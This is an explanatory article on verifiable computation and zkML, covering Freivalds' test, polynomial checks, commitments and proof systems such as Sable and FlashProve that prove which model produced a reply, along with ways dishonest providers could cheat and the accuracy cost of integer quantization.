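# Verifiable computation and zkML: proving that an output came from a stated model or optimizer

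## Checking a computation without repeating it

Verifiable computation is a branch of cryptography in which one party, the prover, runs a computation and attaches a proof that it did so as stated. Another party, the verifier, checks the proof with far less work than running the computation again. When the computation is a machine-learning model, the field is usually called zkML. Theorists worked out the main ideas in the 1980s and 1990s, but for a long time proofs took far too much computation to be practical. Thaler (2023) estimates in *Proofs, Arguments, and Zero-Knowledge*, a survey of the field, that a naive implementation of the early theory would take trillions of years to produce a proof, even for very short computations.

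Suppose a small freight company pays for access to a hosted language model, describes its two depots, and asks which one to close. It receives a recommendation to close the northern one, with no evidence of where the answer came from. According to *Sable* (Solberg, 2026), a client in this position cannot tell whether the advertised model wrote the answer, whether the provider rounded the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) more coarsely than promised, or whether the answer stops early. The provider has a motive to cheat because a smaller model costs less to run (Qu, Sun and colleagues, *zkGPT*). The company can't check the answer by running the model itself, since the provider may keep the weights secret, and even public weights are little help without the hardware. *Maverick* (Merbaum, Raeisi and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate of $0.55 million to $1 million for a cluster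 that can run Kimi K3, a large open model.

The provider can instead attach a proof to the answer. Solberg writes the claim to prove as y = F(W, x, r), meaning that the fixed procedure F yields the output y from the weights W, the prompt x and a random seed r that the provider did not choose. A valid proof establishes provenance (that the output came from a stated procedure applied to a stated input) but not quality (how well a recommendation serves the recipient's purpose). If F produces poor advice about depots, the proof that F produced it is still valid. The same holds if F is an optimizer, a program that searches for the best plan under given constraints.

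A proof system needs completeness, which means that the verifier accepts an honest prover's true claim. It also needs a small soundness error, which is the largest probability that the verifier accepts a false claim, whatever the prover tries. This probability is not zero because the verifier makes random choices, which let it check the claim with little computation. Repeating the check quickly reduces a large soundness error. If a false claim passes one check with probability 1/2, it passes 40 independent checks with probability below one in a trillion.

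### Freivalds' test

Checking a computation can take less work than doing it. A clear example is a test that Rūsiņš Freivalds published in 1977 for checking the product of two matrices, which are rectangular grids of numbers. The test is relevant here because multiplying by matrices accounts for most of the work in a language model.

Write a matrix row by row, and let A = [[1, 2], [3, 4]] and B = [[5, 6], [7, 8]]. Each entry of the product AB combines a row of A with a column of B. The bottom right entry, for instance, is 3·6 + 4·8 = 50, and the full product is [[19, 22], [43, 50]]. Now suppose that a prover sends C = [[19, 22], [43, 51]], with 51 in place of 50. The verifier picks a random vector, say x = (3, 5), and does the following:

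- It multiplies B by x, which gives (5·3 + 6·5, 7·3 + 8·5) = (45, 61).
- It multiplies A by that result, which gives (1·45 + 2·61, 3·45 + 4·61) = (167, 379).
- It multiplies the claimed product C by x, which gives (19·3 + 22·5, 43·3 + 51·5) = (167, 384).

If C were the true product, both calculations would give the same vector, because (AB)x = A(Bx). The second entries differ (379 and 384), so the verifier rejects C without computing AB.

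For matrices this small, the test takes more work than the product, with 12 multiplications instead of 8. But the work for the test grows with the square of the matrix size n, while the work for the ordinary method grows with the cube. At n = 4,096, the ordinary method needs 4,096³ multiplications, about 6.9 × 10¹⁰. The test needs three products of a matrix and a vector, or 3 × 4,096² multiplications, about 5.0 × 10⁷, which is smaller by a factor of about 1,365. Faster multiplication methods exist whose work grows roughly as n^2.37, but Thaler calls the fastest of them impractical, and n^2.37 still outgrows n². *Efficiently Correcting Matrix Products* (Gasieniec, 2016) credits Freivalds' result with opening up the study of certifying algorithms, in which verifying an output should take substantially less work than recomputing it.

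In the example, C is wrong by 1 in one place, and the two results differ by exactly the second entry of x, so the false product passes only if that entry is 0. In general, each wrong entry of C is multiplied by one entry of x. Once the other entries of x are fixed, at most one value of that entry makes the errors in the row cancel. If the verifier draws each entry at random from q possible values, the false product therefore passes with probability at most 1/q. *Secure Private and Adaptive Matrix Multiplication Beyond the Singleton Bound* (2021) relies on this bound to catch dishonest workers in a distributed computation. Raskhodnikova (2022), in *Randomness in Computing*, uses only 0 and 1 as entries, which gives an error probability of at most 1/2 per try and 2⁻ᵏ after k tries. Twenty tries bring it below one in a million and, at n = 4,096, still take about 68 times less computation than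 the product.

If the prover had known in advance that x would be (3, 5), it could have sent (48, 47) as the bottom row instead of (43, 50). Both entries are wrong, but 48·3 + 47·5 = 379, so the test would have passed. The verifier must therefore draw x after the prover has sent C, or at least in a way that the prover could not foresee. Much of the later machinery exists to preserve this order.

### Finite fields and low-degree polynomials

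The test needs a finite set of numbers in which arithmetic is exact, and a finite field meets both requirements. The simplest kind is the whole numbers from 0 to p − 1 for a prime p, with every result replaced by its remainder after division by p. Addition, subtraction and multiplication then work as usual, as does division by anything except 0. In Thaler's example, p = 5. Since 3·2 = 6 leaves remainder 1, dividing by 3 is the same as multiplying by 2, so 4/3 is 3, with no rounding. Solberg's system uses the prime p = 2³¹ − 2²⁴ + 1 = 2,130,706,433, whose elements fit in a machine word. Over that field, a single run of Freivalds' test misses a false product with probability below one in two billion.

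Most proof systems rely on a fact about polynomials, which are expressions such as 2 + x + x². The degree of a polynomial in one variable is its highest power, here 2. A nonzero polynomial of degree d has at most d roots, the points where its value is 0. Two different polynomials of degree at most d therefore agree at no more than d points, because their difference is a nonzero polynomial of degree at most d with a root wherever they agree.

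Encoding lists as polynomials turns a small difference between them into a large one. The lists (2, 1, 1) and (2, 1, 0) differ in one place out of three. Used as coefficients, they give the polynomials 2 + x + x² and 2 + x. Over the field with 11 elements, these polynomials agree at x = 0 and differ at the other ten points. A verifier that compares them at one random point will probably detect the difference.

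At realistic sizes, comparing two polynomials at one random point will almost certainly detect a difference. Suppose two offices each hold a file of a million characters and want to know whether the files are identical. One office treats its characters as the coefficients of a polynomial over the field with p = 2⁶¹ − 1 elements, picks a random point r, and sends r and the polynomial's value there, about 16 bytes in all. The other office evaluates its own polynomial at r and compares the values. If the files differ, the values match with probability at most 999,999/p, about 4 × 10⁻¹³.

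Thaler presents Freivalds' test in the same way, with x = (1, r, r², …) for a single random r. Each entry of Cx is then a polynomial evaluated at r, with a row of C as its coefficients. The error rises to at most (n − 1)/p, which is about 2 × 10⁻⁶ for n = 4,096 and Solberg's prime, but the verifier needs only one random number instead of 4,096.

The Schwartz–Zippel lemma extends the fact to several variables. The total degree of a polynomial is the largest sum of exponents in any term, so x·y has total degree 2. In the form Katz gives in *ZK Proofs*, a nonzero polynomial of total degree d in n variables over a field with q elements has at most d·qⁿ⁻¹ roots. A random point is therefore a root with probability at most d/q. The bound can be close to the actual number of roots. Over the field with 11 elements, it allows x·y at most 22 roots among the 121 points, and x·y has 21, which are the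 points where x or y is 0.

Using several variables keeps the polynomial's degree low. The ordinary method for multiplying two matrices of size 4,096 produces 2³⁶ intermediate products. A polynomial in one variable with that many coefficients can have degree 2³⁶ − 1, which exceeds Solberg's p, so the bound is useless. A polynomial in 36 variables can instead store one product at each of the 2³⁶ ways to set the variables to 0 or 1, with degree at most one in each variable. Its total degree is at most 36, so the polynomials for two different tables agree at a random point with probability at most 36/p, or about 1.7 × 10⁻⁸. For more safety, a designer can keep the data in the small field and draw the random points from a larger field built on top of it. Solberg uses one with about 2¹²⁴ elements for most of the verifier's questions.

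### From one matrix product to a whole model

Freivalds' test alone is of little use to the freight company. To run it, the verifier needs both matrices, and one of them holds the provider's weights. The test also saves no work when a model writes its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, because each step multiplies a matrix by a single vector. Merbaum and colleagues point out that to check a claimed product Mx, the verifier would have to multiply M by a random vector, which takes as much work as computing Mx. They avoid this by preprocessing the matrix once and reusing the result for many questions, which requires a model with public weights.

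A general method has to cover any computation, so cryptographers first write the computation in a standard form called an arithmetic circuit, which consists of layers of additions and multiplications over a finite field. The entry 3·6 + 4·8 is a circuit with two multiplications in one layer and one addition in the next. The full product of two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices takes one layer of 2³⁶ multiplications followed by twelve layers of additions, each adding the remaining numbers in pairs.

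Keeping the weights secret requires two more tools, commitments and zero-knowledge proofs. A commitment is a short published value that fixes data without revealing them. The provider publishes a commitment to its weights before any client asks a question, and it cannot later swap in other weights without breaking the commitment. A zero-knowledge proof reveals nothing beyond the truth of the claim. It therefore hides the witness, which is the private data that make the claim true, here the weights and the intermediate values of the computation. Thaler's example is a password, x. Alice has published z = h(x), where h is a function that nobody can feasibly invert, and she wants to convince Bob that she published z. The witness is x, and sending it would let anyone who saw it impersonate her, so she sends a zero-knowledge proof instead.

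Note that "some x with h(x) = z exists" may be trivially true, which is why Alice has to prove that she *knows* such an x. Weights raise the same issue. A commitment is much shorter than the weights, so in principle many sets of weights match it, and the useful claim is that the provider knows a matching set that yields the output. (People use the name zkML loosely, also for systems without zero knowledge. Solberg's is one, and for that reason it is meant for models with public weights.)

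Proof systems also differ in how powerful a cheating prover they can withstand. An interactive proof is an exchange of questions and answers that protects the verifier even against a cheating prover with unlimited computing power. An argument protects only against provers with limited computing power. Convincing "proofs" of false claims may exist, but finding one would require breaking some cryptosystem, and online banking relies on similar assumptions. Interactive proofs also convince only the party that asks the questions. If the freight company showed its auditor a transcript, the auditor could not rule out that the company and the provider had agreed on the questions beforehand. Arguments can avoid this by taking the questions from a hash function (the Fiat–Shamir transformation), so that the proof becomes a single message that anyone can check. A SNARK (succinct non-interactive argument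 of knowledge) is an argument of this kind whose proof is short and quick to check relative to the computation. Computer Architecture Today's *Zero-Knowledge Proofs* mentions proofs as small as 192 bytes, although other designs produce several megabytes.

Finally, both the prover and the verifier must be efficient. Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum (2017), in *Delegating Computation*, the full version of a 2008 paper, point out that if the honest prover runs in polynomial time (time bounded by a fixed power of the input size), a polynomial-time verifier could do the computation itself. A proof is therefore useful only if the verifier does much less work than that. In a doubly efficient proof, the honest prover runs in polynomial time and the verifier runs in nearly linear time in the input size, so checking takes little longer than reading the input. In lecture slides also titled *Delegating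 Computation*, Kalai further requires the prover's running time to be close to that of the computation itself.

### From 1985 to 2026

In 1985 Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff, and separately Babai, introduced interactive proofs, in which the verifier tosses coins and asks questions. Research in complexity theory mostly gave the honest prover unlimited computing power, which made the results impractical for a cloud provider. In the 1990s Kilian showed how a prover can hash a very long proof down to a short string and then open only the few places the verifier asks about, and Micali removed the interaction, under an idealized assumption about hash functions. Both schemes are arguments, meaning that they are sound only against provers with limited computing power. In 2008 Goldwasser and colleagues introduced the GKR protocol, a doubly efficient interactive proof for circuits with few layers,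 and in 2012 Cormode, Mitzenmacher and Thaler first implemented a system based on it. Proofs for neural networks followed from about 2017, at first for small ones. By Solberg's account, systems in this line handled convolutional networks (a design common in image recognition) in 2021 and language models of up to 13 billion parameters in 2024, in under fifteen minutes per run. In 2026 Anthropic's FlashProve reached Llama 4 Maverick, a model with 400.7 billion parameters, about 16 billion of which are used for any one token.

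## Stating the claim: which model, which input, which output

The formula y = F(W, x, r) leaves open who chooses W, x and r, and a provider that is free to choose all three can prove almost any output. Solberg therefore divides the claim into a public statement and a private witness. The statement consists of a commitment C to the weights, the prompt x, the reply y, a decoding policy, and a nonce n (a random number that the client sends with its question and uses only once). The policy fixes the temperature, which controls how much chance enters the choice of each token. It also fixes the maximum length of a reply and the tokens that end one. The witness is W. The provider has to show that it knows some W for which all of the following hold:

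- C is a commitment to W.
- F, run on W and x with the seed r, produces exactly the tokens of y, where r is a hash of n, C, x and the policy.
- y stops at the right place. Either its last token is a stop token, or it has reached the maximum length, and no earlier token is a stop token.

The stopping rule is needed because F generates a reply from left to right, so the beginning of a genuine reply is also F's output. Suppose the full reply to the freight company is "Close the northern depot, unless the southern lease ends this year." Without the rule, the provider could cut the reply after "depot" and still prove that F generated it. The company also has to know the maximum length in advance, because otherwise the provider could cut the reply at the same place by setting a very low limit afterward.

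### Weights fixed before the question

Without the commitment, the claim would only be that *some* weights exist for which F gives y. For most models, such weights exist for a huge range of outputs. Suppose a toy version of F computes a closure score for each depot, w₁ × cost − w₂ × deliveries, and recommends closing the depot with the higher score. The northern depot has cost 6 and deliveries 5, and the southern one has cost 4 and deliveries 2. With the weights (2, 1), the scores are 7 and 6, so F recommends closing the northern depot. With the weights (1, 1), the scores are 1 and 2, so it recommends closing the southern one. A provider could prove either recommendation, and the freight company would learn nothing from the proof. A language model has billions of weights instead of two, which gives a cheating provider far more freedom.

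A commitment removes this freedom only if the provider publishes it before seeing the question. Otherwise the provider could pick (2, 1) for one client and (1, 1) for the next. The client also has to know which single commitment C belongs to the service it pays for, because a provider that published a thousand commitments in advance and chose among them later would have nearly as much freedom. The useful claim is something like "the weights that the provider committed to on 1 March, for the model it sells under this name, give this output". In the toy example, that claim is true for only one of the two recommendations.

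The client should not get C from the provider alone. Solberg assumes a registry that publishes C when the model is released. If the weights are public, anyone can recompute C from them instead of trusting the registry, but this check isn't possible when the weights are private. Ticong notes in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that users of FlashProve, which hides the weights, must get the commitment from a trusted party that vouches for the model's identity.

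An outside evaluator that has tested the model is an obvious candidate to vouch for the commitment. According to *AViD Workshop 2026*, a workshop report on FAR.AI's website, an auditor or user could find out whether the running model is the one that third parties evaluated, or a modified version for which their results no longer hold. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) reports that in FlashProve, the provider has to repeat the setup for a model after about 16 million requests. Presumably someone then has to vouch for the new commitment too. Solberg's commitment has no such limit, but it does not hide the weights.

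The weights alone also don't determine F. F uses tables and rounding constants, and a server that supplied its own could change F without changing C. Solberg's registry therefore publishes a hash of these constants as well. F is an integer version of the model, in which every step is exact whole-number arithmetic, so the claim is about that version, not the original.

### What a commitment to secret weights leaves open

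Even if a provider committed to its weights long ago and has used them ever since, a client who can't see the weights doesn't know what kind of model they make up. *Hollow-LLM Attack*, by Gong, Liu and Li, shows that a provider can advertise a large architecture and commit to a full set of weights for it, chosen so that a much smaller model gives the same outputs. The provider can then serve clients with only the computation the smaller model needs. Its proofs are still valid because every equation in the claim holds.

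Gong and colleagues stress that this is not a flaw in the soundness of the proof system. The proof ties the output to the committed weights under the declared architecture. It does not measure how much computation the provider did, though people misread it as doing so. Gong and colleagues quote a glossary from Ledger, a maker of cryptocurrency wallets, that lists "details such as model size and parameters" among the contents of such a certificate.

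They call for additional protections that tie a correct output to a verifiable amount of work. They also mention behavioural checks, comparisons with a reference model, and telemetry as ways to catch providers that exaggerate greatly. Their attack does not cover models with public weights or commitments tied to a known reference model.

How much the gap matters depends on why the client cares about size. If an evaluator tested the model behind C on problems like the depot question, a hollow model would have scored like a small one, and the freight company could still rely on that score. A client that pays by parameter count, or takes the count as a sign of good advice, has no such protection.

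### The prompt, including text the client cannot see

Providers often put a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the client may never see, before the client's question. In Solberg's system, Sable, the client converts the text into tokens itself and must receive the full sequence, including any system prompt. If the provider secretly adds text in front, its proof is for a different statement and the client rejects it.

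Many providers would not want to reveal their system prompts. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher, proposes a statement that lets them keep the prompts secret. The provider commits to its hidden prompts, sampling rule and stopping rule together with the weights, so it can't use one prompt for evaluators and another for paying clients under the same commitment. The client still doesn't know what is in the prompt. If it contains an instruction to favour depots that use the provider's logistics software, the proofs will be valid even though the answers are biased.

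A model may also read search results or database entries before it answers. A proof can establish that these were part of the input, but not that they were true. Song explicitly excludes their truth from the claim.

### Selective reporting

Suppose the model recommends closing the southern depot in only 5% of runs. A provider that prefers this answer runs the model fifty times with different seeds. The chance that at least one run gives the preferred answer is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%. The provider then shows the client only that run, with a proof. The proof correctly shows that the committed weights produced this reply from this prompt, but it contains no record of the other runs.

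Sable prevents this because, once the client has fixed the nonce, the commitment, the prompt and the policy, there is only one possible seed and, except where F is undefined, only one reply the provider can prove. The nonce also prevents the provider from reusing a randomly sampled reply it stored when somebody asked the same question earlier, because the old proof is for an old nonce. At temperature 0, the model always picks the token with the highest score, so the seed has no effect and a stored reply is identical to a fresh one. Solberg considers replay harmless in that case.

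The provider must not control any of the four ingredients. If it can freely add hidden text to each prompt, it can try fifty wordings of that text and keep the reply it prefers, even at temperature 0. *FlashProve-Next* has a related gap. Its statement includes nonces from both the client and the server, and Song acknowledges that the system does not protect against a provider that tries many of its own nonces.

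The provider can also refuse to answer. If the client sends a fresh nonce after every failed request, the provider can report errors until it gets a nonce that leads to the reply it wants. In the 5% example, this takes 20 attempts on average. Solberg suggests that clients count refusals for each prompt, or send the nonce only under an agreement that obliges the provider to answer. Reusing the nonce after a failure would also help, because the seed, and therefore the reply, would stay the same.

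These measures protect the client that chose the nonce, but not the people to whom the client later shows the answer. Consider a manager at the freight company who has already decided to close the northern depot. The manager could ask fifty times, with new nonces or slightly different descriptions of the depots, and take the most convincing reply to the board. Its proof would be valid. To rule this out, the board would need a claim with more in it:

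- The manager has to put the exact question on record before asking it.
- The nonce has to come from somewhere else, such as a public source of random numbers that publishes its next value only after the question is on record.
- A log that the manager cannot edit has to show every question the company sent about the depots.

### What FlashProve and Sable prove

FlashProve and Sable prove quite different statements about language models. The difference is easier to understand with some knowledge of how a provider can check a finished reply. A language model computes scores for the next token at every position of its input, so the provider can run the model once over the prompt and reply together and compare each reply token with the scores at the position before it. For a prompt of 100 tokens and a reply of 50, this pass covers 149 positions, because the model never has to read the final token.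 The reply's tokens were chosen at the last 50 of these positions.

Sable checks all 50 choices exactly, whereas FlashProve by default checks only one token per proof. Each proof covers a window of up to 1,024 tokens and shows that a given token is the window's greedy successor, the token the model scores highest to come next. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports a speed of about 110 tokens per second, but that figure includes all the tokens in the window, most of which may be prompt.

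FlashProve also has an optional policy that checks every token of a stored reply but lets tokens deviate from the model's top choice within set limits. This check is looser because providers normally generate replies with floating-point arithmetic, which rounds differently from the integer version. Ticong reports that none of 192 such stored replies matched the integer version's top choice at every position, so an exact check would have rejected all of them even though they were honestly generated. Under the looser check, acceptance does not establish how the text was produced. In principle, another model could have written it, as long as each token stayed within the limits.

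| | FlashProve, default | FlashProve, whole reply | Sable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reply tokens checked | One | All | All |
| Standard for each token | Must be the top choice | May deviate within set limits | Must match exactly |
| Random sampling | Not covered | Not covered | Covered, with the seed from the client's nonce |
| Reply that stops too early | Passes as a shorter reply | Passes as a shorter reply | Fails |
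| Longest text | 1,024 tokens | 1,024 tokens | 16,384 tokens in Solberg's tests |
| Weights | Secret | Secret | Public |

Much of this comparison comes from Solberg, who built one of the two systems. But Ticong, working from FlashProve's documentation, describes the one-token default the same way, and Merbaum and colleagues also say FlashProve's benchmark proves a single next token after a 1,024-token prompt.

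Checking a single token is sometimes enough. If the freight company's prompt ends with "Answer with N or S only", the one token that FlashProve checks is the whole recommendation. For an answer of several paragraphs, the company would need to request the whole-reply policy and look at the limits, or use a system such as Sable.

Song's statement covers more than either of the others, including hidden prompts and ordinary floating-point inference, but it only bounds the fraction of the computation that falls outside the permitted rounding error and the fraction of tokens that break the sampling rule. With the default thresholds of 0.5, a provider could replace just under half of the tokens in every reply and still pass. Song chose these defaults to catch providers that cut costs by sending requests to a cheaper model, which makes practically the whole computation wrong, so random checks will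 detect it.

Such thresholds work poorly for recommendations, where changing "northern" to "southern" reverses the advice. Lowering them to 0.1 raises the number of random checks from 315 to 2,073 and multiplies the proving work by about 6.6. Even at 0.1, one wrong word in a 50-token reply would be within the limit.

### A ranked feed

Many recommendations are ranked lists of items rather than text. In 2023 Twitter published source code for its recommendation algorithm, but not the trained weights. Daniel Kang and co-authors proposed that Twitter commit to the weights and prove that it ranked people's feeds with them. At the 2024 EuroSys conference, Kang and other co-authors presented ZKML, a system that could prove runs of several realistic models, including the one behind Twitter's recommendations.

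Such a proof leaves out an important part of how a feed comes about. Suppose that a platform publishes the scoring rule 2 × likes + 5 × replies − 4 × reports and promises to show each reader the three posts with the highest scores. For one reader there are five posts:

| Post | Likes | Replies | Reports | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 1 | 0 | 25 |
| B | 4 | 3 | 0 | 23 |
| C | 6 | 1 | 1 | 13 |
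| D | 12 | 4 | 0 | 44 |
| E | 2 | 0 | 0 | 4 |

The reader should see D, A and B. But D criticizes the platform, so the platform leaves it out of the list it passes to the scoring model, and the reader sees A, B and C. The platform can still give a valid proof that it scored and sorted A, B, C and E correctly, because D was never part of the input. The platform could also keep D in the list but enter 3 likes and no replies, which lowers D's score from 44 to 6 and has the same effect on the feed.

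Posts can also go missing without bad intent. A large platform can't score every post for every reader, so an earlier step picks a manageable number of candidates. If that step drops a post, there is no score to prove.

To close the gap, the claim must define the candidates, such as all posts from the last 24 hours by accounts that the reader follows. The platform then commits to its whole database at a stated time, including the counts of likes, replies and reports, and proves that the candidate list contains every entry that fits the definition. This is easiest if the database is sorted by author and then by time. Each author's recent posts then form an unbroken run, and the platform only has to show that the entry just before the run is too old (or belongs to another author) and that the entry just after it belongs to the next author.

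This still doesn't help if the platform never entered D in the database, or entered it with the wrong counts. The author of D could discover the omission by asking for a proof that the post is in the committed database, but readers who have never heard of D would have no reason to ask.

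## Turning a model into exact arithmetic

The claim y = F(W, x, r) only makes sense if F gives exactly one output for each choice of weights, prompt and seed. Language models, as providers normally run them, don't meet this condition because they use floating-point arithmetic, in which the result of a sum depends on the order of the additions. Exact proofs therefore cover an integer version of the model, which gives slightly different and usually slightly worse results.

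### Why the order of additions matters

A floating-point number keeps a fixed number of significant digits, so the result of an addition may have to be rounded. Suppose a machine keeps three decimal digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. Working from left to right, it gets 100 + 0.4 = 100.4, which rounds to 100, and adding the other 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100 + 0.8 = 100.8, which rounds to 101.

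A GPU splits a long sum into parts, sums each part in parallel and then adds the results. The split depends on the kernel (the small program that carries out one operation on the GPU), and the software chooses the kernel partly by the size of the matrices. That size depends on the batch, the group of requests that the server processes together. So the scores a model computes for the freight company's prompt can change because other clients sent requests at the same time.

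The changes are tiny, but a model that writes one token at a time can amplify them. Suppose "northern" scores 14.2031 and "southern" scores 14.2030. A rounding difference in the fourth decimal place reverses their order, and the model then continues from "Close the southern", so every later token may change.

*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) found that nearly all of these differences, often described as random noise, have a fixed cause. Repeated runs matched in every bit when the GPU type, software versions, number format, division of work between GPUs and batch size were all held constant. The content of the other requests in the batch never affected the result. The only randomness came from a kernel, used for some compressed models, that adds partial results in whatever order they finish.

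In principle, a provider could make F well defined by recording these conditions. Cankaya wrote a program that reproduces the GPU's results bit for bit on an ordinary processor, so an auditor with the weights could check a computation by repeating it. Proving such a computation is much harder, because the proof would have to cover every rounding. An A100, a common data-centre GPU, adds eight products at a time and cuts off the extra digits after each step. For a sum of 5,120 products, a typical length in a 32-billion-parameter model, that means about 640 roundings in a fixed order. Cankaya also needed a 4 GB table to reproduce one GPU instruction for exponentials. With whole numbers, the 5,120-product sum needs no rounding until the end.

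### Whole numbers with a scale

To replace fractions by whole numbers, the designer picks a scale, such as 1/64, and rounds every number to the nearest multiple of it. This is called quantization. The weights 0.37 and −1.24 become 24 and −79, because 0.37 · 64 = 23.68 and −1.24 · 64 = −79.36. The inputs 1.50 and 0.80 become 96 and 51. The weighted sum is then

24 · 96 − 79 · 51 = 2,304 − 4,029 = −1,725.

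Each product includes the scale factor twice, so the result represents −1,725/4,096, or about −0.421. The exact answer is 0.555 − 0.992 = −0.437. All of the error comes from rounding the four numbers at the start, and the order of the additions has no effect.

The next layer needs small numbers again, so the model has to bring −1,725 back to the scale 1/64. Since −1,725/64 is about −26.95, the right value is −27. An arithmetic circuit can't round, but it can check a rounded value c that the prover supplies, by testing whether

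0 ≤ −1,725 + 32 − 64c < 64.

For c = −27, the middle expression is 35, so the test passes. The test fails for c = −26, which gives −29, and for c = −28, which gives 99. Only one whole number passes, so the prover cannot use any other value for c.

Solberg's system, Sable, uses this test throughout. Its weights and the inputs to its matrix products are whole numbers from −127 to 127. Because some rows of inputs contain much larger numbers than others, Sable picks a separate scale for each row of inputs and normally one for each column of weights. A single large entry can still make the rest of its row inaccurate. If a row contains 100 and 0.3, the scale that makes 100 fit rounds 0.3 to zero. To reduce this error, Sable multiplies the model's internal vectors by a random rotation, which spreads large entries over the whole row. Without rounding, the rotation would not change the model's output.

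### Softmax and normalization as tables

Most, but not all, of a language model's operations are additions and multiplications. Attention, the step that determines how much each earlier token counts, uses an operation called softmax to turn scores into shares that add up to 1. Softmax raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their total. The circuit can't do either step directly, so the integer version uses tables fixed in advance.

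Sable subtracts each score from the largest one and looks up 1,024 · e^(−difference), rounded to a whole number. For scores of 5, 4 and 2, the differences are 0, 1 and 3, and the entries are 1,024, 377 and 51. Dividing each entry by their sum, 1,452, gives shares within 0.02 percentage points of the true ones. A token whose score is more than about 7.6 below the largest gets an entry of 0, and therefore a share of 0.

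To divide by 1,452, Sable multiplies by a reciprocal from another table. That table covers only numbers from 2¹⁵ to 2¹⁶, so the model first doubles 1,452 five times to get 46,464. The entry for 46,464 is 2³²/46,464, rounded to 92,436. Multiplying by 92,436 and then dropping the last 27 binary digits gives almost exactly the same result as dividing by 1,452. Normalization, which rescales a row of numbers to a standard size, works the same way, with a table of inverse square roots.

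Sable's fixed tables have 2²⁶ rows in total, about 67 million. The prover uses a lookup argument to show that every input-output pair it used is in these tables. The tables also list the numbers from 0 to 63, so the test "0 ≤ t < 64" is another lookup.

### Wrap-around

A finer scale would reduce the rounding error. With a scale of 1/1,024 instead of 1/64, the weighted sum is −0.4368, close to the exact −0.437. But the whole number that represents it grows in magnitude from −1,725 to −457,986, and a finite field has only p different numbers. In Sable, p is just under 2³¹. A sum of 2¹⁵ products of 8-bit numbers can reach almost 2²⁹, and the total in a softmax over a million tokens can reach 2³⁰.

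Numbers that differ by a multiple of p are the same element of the field. An equation can therefore hold in the field but be false for ordinary whole numbers, and a dishonest prover can exploit this. For example, suppose p is the small prime 101 and the model has to divide 10 by 4 and round, with halves rounded up. A proposed answer c passes the test if 10 + 2 − 4c is 0, 1, 2 or 3. The right answer, 3, gives 0 and passes. But 28 gives −100, which equals 1 in this field, so it also passes.

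The remedy is to limit the size of every number involved. If the dividend lies between −48 and 48 and the proof shows that c lies between −12 and 12, the expression lies between −94 and 98. It can then equal 0, 1, 2 or 3 in the field only if it has that value as an ordinary number.

Sable's normalization multiplies S, the sum of a row's squares, by a power of two when S is too small for the table. For S = 2, the factor 2¹⁴ gives 32,768. For S = 130,050, the same factor gives 2,130,739,200, which is p + 32,767 and so equals 32,767 in the field. Without a further check, a prover could treat a row with S = 130,050 as if S were about 2 and get its scale wrong by a factor of about 255. Sable prevents this by requiring S to be below 2¹⁶ whenever it uses such a factor. Solberg tested the rule with a forged proof of this kind, and the verifier rejected it. When Solberg removed the rule from both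 prover and verifier, the forgery passed.

A larger field avoids the problem. zkGPT and similar systems use fields in which one element can hold any intermediate value of the model, but those elements don't fit in a machine word, so every multiplication takes longer. FlashProve uses a 64-bit field, which is between the small and large fields in size.

The limits also leave F undefined for any input that would push an intermediate number out of its permitted range. An honest prover cannot complete a proof for such an input. Solberg looked for these inputs in about 3.45 million tokens of ordinary text and in 160 sequences designed to cause trouble, and found none for any of three models. Someone who knows the weights might still construct one, which would give a provider a genuine excuse for refusing to answer that prompt.

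### What the integer version loses

Solberg compared Sable's integer versions of three open Qwen models with the 16-bit floating-point originals. To compare next-token predictions, Solberg split the WikiText-2 test set, a collection of Wikipedia articles, into 145 windows of 2,048 tokens. At each position, both versions were given the same preceding text, and Solberg recorded whether they scored the same next token highest. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts the actual text, so lower is better. MMLU has 14,042 multiple-choice questions from many subjects, and GSM8K has 1,319 school mathematics problems.

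| Model | Same top token | Increase in perplexity | MMLU score, 16-bit and integer | GSM8K score, 16-bit and integer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 86.3% | 8.3% | 83.2%, 81.8% | 88.6%, 88.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 82.4% | 6.6% | 81.8%, 80.4% | 93.9%, 92.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 88.7% | 1.9% | 79.6%, 78.0% | 92.7%, 91.4% |

On the two Qwen3 models, the integer version loses at most 1.6 percentage points on MMLU and 1.7 on GSM8K. But if token disagreements were independent, 86.3% agreement per token would mean that only about 6 in 10,000 replies of 50 tokens fully match the original model's. The true share is probably higher, since a model's own replies are more predictable than Wikipedia text. The benchmark scores fall so little because a different word often leads to the same answer.

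Solberg found that on MMLU, rounding shifts the gap between the model's two best answers by about the same amount in all three models. The Qwen3 models change their answers more often mainly because their gaps are smaller. If the same holds for the freight company's depots, the two versions will nearly always agree when one depot is clearly the better one to close, and will disagree mostly when the options are nearly tied.

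Worse arithmetic does not explain all of the accuracy loss on GSM8K. The integer version of Qwen3-32B began 527 of its 1,319 answers in a step-by-step style, compared with 92 for the original, and both versions were wrong more often in those answers than in direct ones. When the integer version answered directly, it was right almost as often as the original (94.2% compared with 94.6%).

Less evidence is available for FlashProve. According to Solberg, Anthropic reports that the integer version's top token differs from the 16-bit model's at 6.8% and 9.4% of positions in two sets of Wikipedia text, but gives no task scores. Sable's comparable figures range from 11.3% to 17.6%, but they are for different models, so the comparison doesn't show which integer format is better.

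Using 8-bit numbers does not alone explain Sable's loss, since two common 8-bit versions of Qwen2.5-32B raise perplexity by only 0.7% and 1.6%. To find the cause, Solberg made individual steps more precise and measured again. Computing softmax in floating point didn't help, so the exponential table seems harmless. Using 12 bits instead of 8 for queries and keys, the vectors that attention multiplies to get its scores, removed 37% of the gap, but Solberg did not find what causes the rest.

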